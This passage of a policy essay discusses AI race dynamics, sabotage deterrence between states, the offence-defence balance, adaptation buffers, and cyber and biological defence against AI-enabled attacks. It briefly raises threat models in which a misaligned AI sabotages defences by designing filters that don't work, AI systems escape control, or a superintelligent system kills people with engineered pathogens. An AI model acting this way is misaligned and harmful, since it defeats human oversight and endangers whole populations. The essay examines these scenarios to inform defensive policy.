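Trump's position leaves little room for such a trade for now. He told reporters in September that America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that a leader does not open its technology to others, CBS News reports. Most measurements put China well under a year behind. A president who overestimates his lead will see less reason to make concessions in exchange for restraint and will underestimate what he could lose by racing. The testing practices that Bessent hoped to discuss in Shenzhen would be a modest exception.

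### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage would restrain rivals without any agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. They recommend that states make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

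Sabotage may be a more credible threat than restarting a race. In Gan's model, a country that discovers cheating can respond only by resuming its own development, which may be too slow or too dangerous. A country able to disable the other side's data centre would not need to match its progress. The threat of sabotage could therefore support a pause that both sides wanted but did not trust each other to keep.

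The main objection is that nobody can say exactly what should trigger an attack. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence may be a busy data centre and some intercepted messages. Rendall and colleagues observe that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, and two governments may read the same evidence differently. If only one warning in ten reflects a real bid for dominance, a state that acts on every warning will attack nine harmless projects for each dangerous one. If it waits until it is certain, the rival's agents may already be running elsewhere or able to protect the data centre.

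## If the know-how spreads anyway, can defenders keep up?

Defenders can probably keep up where they can fix weaknesses quickly and recover from attacks they fail to stop. Much of computer security is like this, but defence against engineered diseases may not be. The question matters even if leaders pause or keep their methods secret, because those measures mostly delay the spread of know-how, and a delay helps little unless someone uses it to prepare.

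### Why the balance differs by field

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) measure it in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* by comparing how much each side must invest. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance favours the defender. The balance depends on the attacker's objective, the type of conflict and who is fighting, so AI can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

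The balance can also shift when both sides invest more. A country that can afford a wall along only half its border gets little protection, because invaders go round it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and invaders can no longer go round it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker is left with an average of *A*(1 − *D*/*N*) usable flaws. The table shows the result for 100 flaws when both sides search equally well. The last column assumes instead that defenders repair only half of the flaws they find.

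| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better search tools help attackers until each side finds half the flaws, and help defenders after that. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, every improvement in the tools helps attackers. An agent that is very good at finding flaws could therefore make a hospital less safe if the hospital can't install the repairs.

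This shift towards defence also requires that defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles, because its own interceptors would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an even chance of stopping a missile and the ship fires two at each, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. That means 2.5 hits from 10 missiles and 25 from 100, so growth on both sides brings more hits. They leave pathogen attacks to future work. Those could be worse for the defender, since a pathogen that gets through can multiply.

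Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is more optimistic about technology in general, partly because death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, defending a city against nuclear weapons is close to impossible, yet no state has used one in war since 1945.

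### The adaptation buffer

Followers get a dangerous capability some time after the leader does. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer, because defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She would rather use that time to prepare than try to stop the spread permanently, since any given capability keeps getting cheaper to develop. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so governments would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

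Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar. To protect against disease, she suggests better monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches. Many of them don't need AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of spread.

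Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread or by forecasting the capability earlier. Suppose power companies need 18 months to replace vulnerable equipment, and followers arrive six months after the leader. If the companies start when the leader announces its model, they are exposed for 12 months. Delaying the followers by three months would cut the exposure to nine months. A reliable forecast a year before the announcement would eliminate it if the companies acted on the forecast. A laboratory that keeps a new capability secret shortens the buffer, because defenders lose time they could have spent preparing.

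Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several threats could also arrive together if AI advances very fast. Her argument covers people who misuse AI, not systems that escape control, and she is much less hopeful that gradual adaptation would work against machines more capable than people.

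### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes speeding up the development of technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't give more power to a central authority. The second condition matters to him because a central protector, such as the officials who run a worldwide surveillance system, can become a danger itself.

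Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applies the idea to a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent system kills most people with engineered diseases. He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, tests that show people within hours that they are infected by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. In a population without immunity, someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would reduce this to one or fewer and the disease would stop spreading.

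This result depends heavily on how many people the measures reach. If each measure reached only half the population, and everyone mixed evenly, a crude calculation suggests they would together cut transmission about threefold instead of 18-fold. That would still stop a disease that each patient passes to 2.5 others, but not measles or a weapon designed to spread like it.

Buterin expects software to favour defenders in the end. Once good tools for finding flaws are widely available, developers can run them before releasing a program, leaving few flaws for attackers to find. He accepts that flaws will remain in less important software and in programs where it is hard to work out what people want the program to do. He also thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. His solution therefore includes some spread of know-how, though he doesn't conclude that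 faster progress at the frontier is good merely because it is open.

The criticism he finds most compelling is that there may be only a few years to build these defenses. He agrees that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, as in the scenario, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings. This is a fair answer to that scenario, but it is weaker if AI can design a pathogen years before robots can refit buildings, because the attacker needs one laboratory while the defender has millions of buildings to improve. It also assumes that the second-strongest AI is on the defenders' side. A misaligned system whose goals favored the attack could design filters that don't work.

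Buterin also considers measures beyond defence. To encourage better security, he would consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. If stronger measures proved necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies approve their use every week. Cutting compute would lengthen what Toner calls the buffer.

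### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in rejecting limits on access. They argue for resilience, which means making harm less likely when a shock comes, such as a leak of model weights, and limiting the damage if harm occurs. Nonproliferation depends on keeping powerful AI in few hands, so one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat it. It also leaves many customers dependent on the same few models, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere that model is used.

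In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated tools for finding software flaws. For years these tools have searched on a scale no person can match, and anyone could download them. They still became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The early internet was less well defended, and fifteen-year-olds could knock out leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think government help might have reduced the damage.

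Critics doubt that such precedents will hold. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so slow change to date does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its author thinks the policy conclusions may still be correct, because it is even more important for defences to keep pace with an abnormal technology.

A deeper problem is that resilience usually improves through failure. Companies learned to patch software because worms had cost them billions of dollars, but they survived those losses. An attack that kills a large part of the population would not leave the same chance to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their measures, such as encouraging open releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. Other measures, such as warning systems and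 legal protection for researchers, should help whatever AI turns out to be like.

Resilience also needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the American government is bad at providing. Restricting a handful of companies is much easier, though the two argue that restrictions gain a few months at most, so preparing for spread is the urgent task. But defenders could use those months to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, which puts them closer to Toner than their rejection of nonproliferation suggests.

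### What can defenders repair before followers arrive?

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested whether agents can carry out all 32 steps of an attack on its simulated company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 30%, an attacker who could try five times without being stopped would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But a real company with active defenders might notice the first attempt.

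Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Moonshot or Zhipu would match it between late October 2026 and April 2027, according to scaling01's forecasts.

Giving defenders early access to the leader's model works best if a follower's model mostly finds the same flaws. Suppose defenders use the leader's model to find 80 of a system's 100 flaws, and attackers later find 60 with a weaker model. If defenders have repaired all 80, attackers can use none of their 60 when those are all among the 80, and 12 when the two searches are unrelated. If defenders have repaired only half of the 80, attackers can use 30 in the first case and 36 in the second, so slow repair does more harm in this example than differences between the models.

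A company that runs software on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once. A hospital may have to wait for a supplier, test the repair and find a time to switch off the affected machine. Suppose 10,000 organizations need the same repair. If half of those still exposed install it each month, about 156 remain exposed after six months. If half install it every three months instead, 2,500 remain exposed. The organizations that wait may be worse off than before, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw is. Anthropic lists racing to exploit newly repaired flaws among the methods of opportunistic hackers.

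Attackers are also getting faster. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer recognized it. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to detect a tool, but Anthropic warns that such attackers may now adapt before the new detection reaches everyone.

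The same report suggests that a buffer can last roughly nine months. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-backed group had used AI to run largely autonomous attacks. By August 2026, every class of attacker it investigated was working this way, including lone individuals. Some of them may have adopted the method earlier, so the buffer may have been shorter.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos. Limited access and safeguards may have kept attackers from using those models, but Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, and weaker models were evidently good enough for many crimes. Attackers can also get around restricted access by compromising someone who has it. One attacker stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

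Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. A large software company can use an early model immediately, while a small water company may have nobody who knows how to use it. Sending someone to install fixes would help the water company more than giving it the model. Staged release also creates exclusive access, which could help someone planning a coup.

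### Can defenders keep up in biology?

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Toner took a similar statement by OpenAI as a sign that the buffer had already begun for known pathogens.

The best direct evidence is a randomized trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It tested whether 153 novices did better at laboratory work with AI models from mid-2025 than with the internet alone. In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group without it.

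Too few participants succeeded for the trial to rule out an important effect. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of nine percentage points to a rise of six, and a six-point rise would nearly double the success rate. The models are also more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about current agents or people who already have some training.

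More than nine in ten participants failed with or without AI, which suggests that practical skill was a large part of the difficulty. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that an attacker needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge as well as information. Governments can make materials harder to get now by tracking dangerous ones and requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what they are making. Such checks work whichever model the attacker used. They also involve far fewer organizations than cleaning the air in every building, so governments could plausibly introduce them within a short buffer.

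The checks would protect less against an expert who can make DNA without ordering it, or a state with its own laboratories. If such an attacker released a contagious pathogen, defenders would need the slower measures that Toner and Buterin recommend. Buterin argues that defences would deter a powerful AI system with a lot to lose if they made an attack likely to fail at least partly. They would not deter someone who wanted mass death regardless of the consequences and who might be satisfied with a partial success.

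### When spread would be survivable

The world could survive the spread of a dangerous capability if defenders could deploy protection within the buffer and the first successful attack could not do irreparable harm. Both conditions matter because some defences will be late and none will stop every attack.

If attackers cause four serious blackouts during the 12 months that power companies remain exposed, and engineers restore power within days, the damage is bad but the companies can recover and learn from it. If a gap of the same length carried a 5% chance of a pandemic that destroys civilization, a single gap might look tolerable. But each new capability can open another, and after ten such gaps the chance of disaster would be about 40%.

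Most cyberattacks meet the second condition if the victims keep backups and can run essential services by hand. An attack that disabled many power grids or hospitals at once might not meet it. Biological attacks meet it only if defenders can contain the disease after its first release. These differences are a reason to restrict some capabilities longer than others. Developers could give defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws, then release it widely later. They could keep help with contagious pathogens out of public models for as long as possible.

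Neither condition would hold if Herd is right that whoever attacks first with a superintelligent system probably wins. The buffer lets defenders prepare only for attacks they can foresee, and the first successful attack by such a system might leave no one able to repair the damage.
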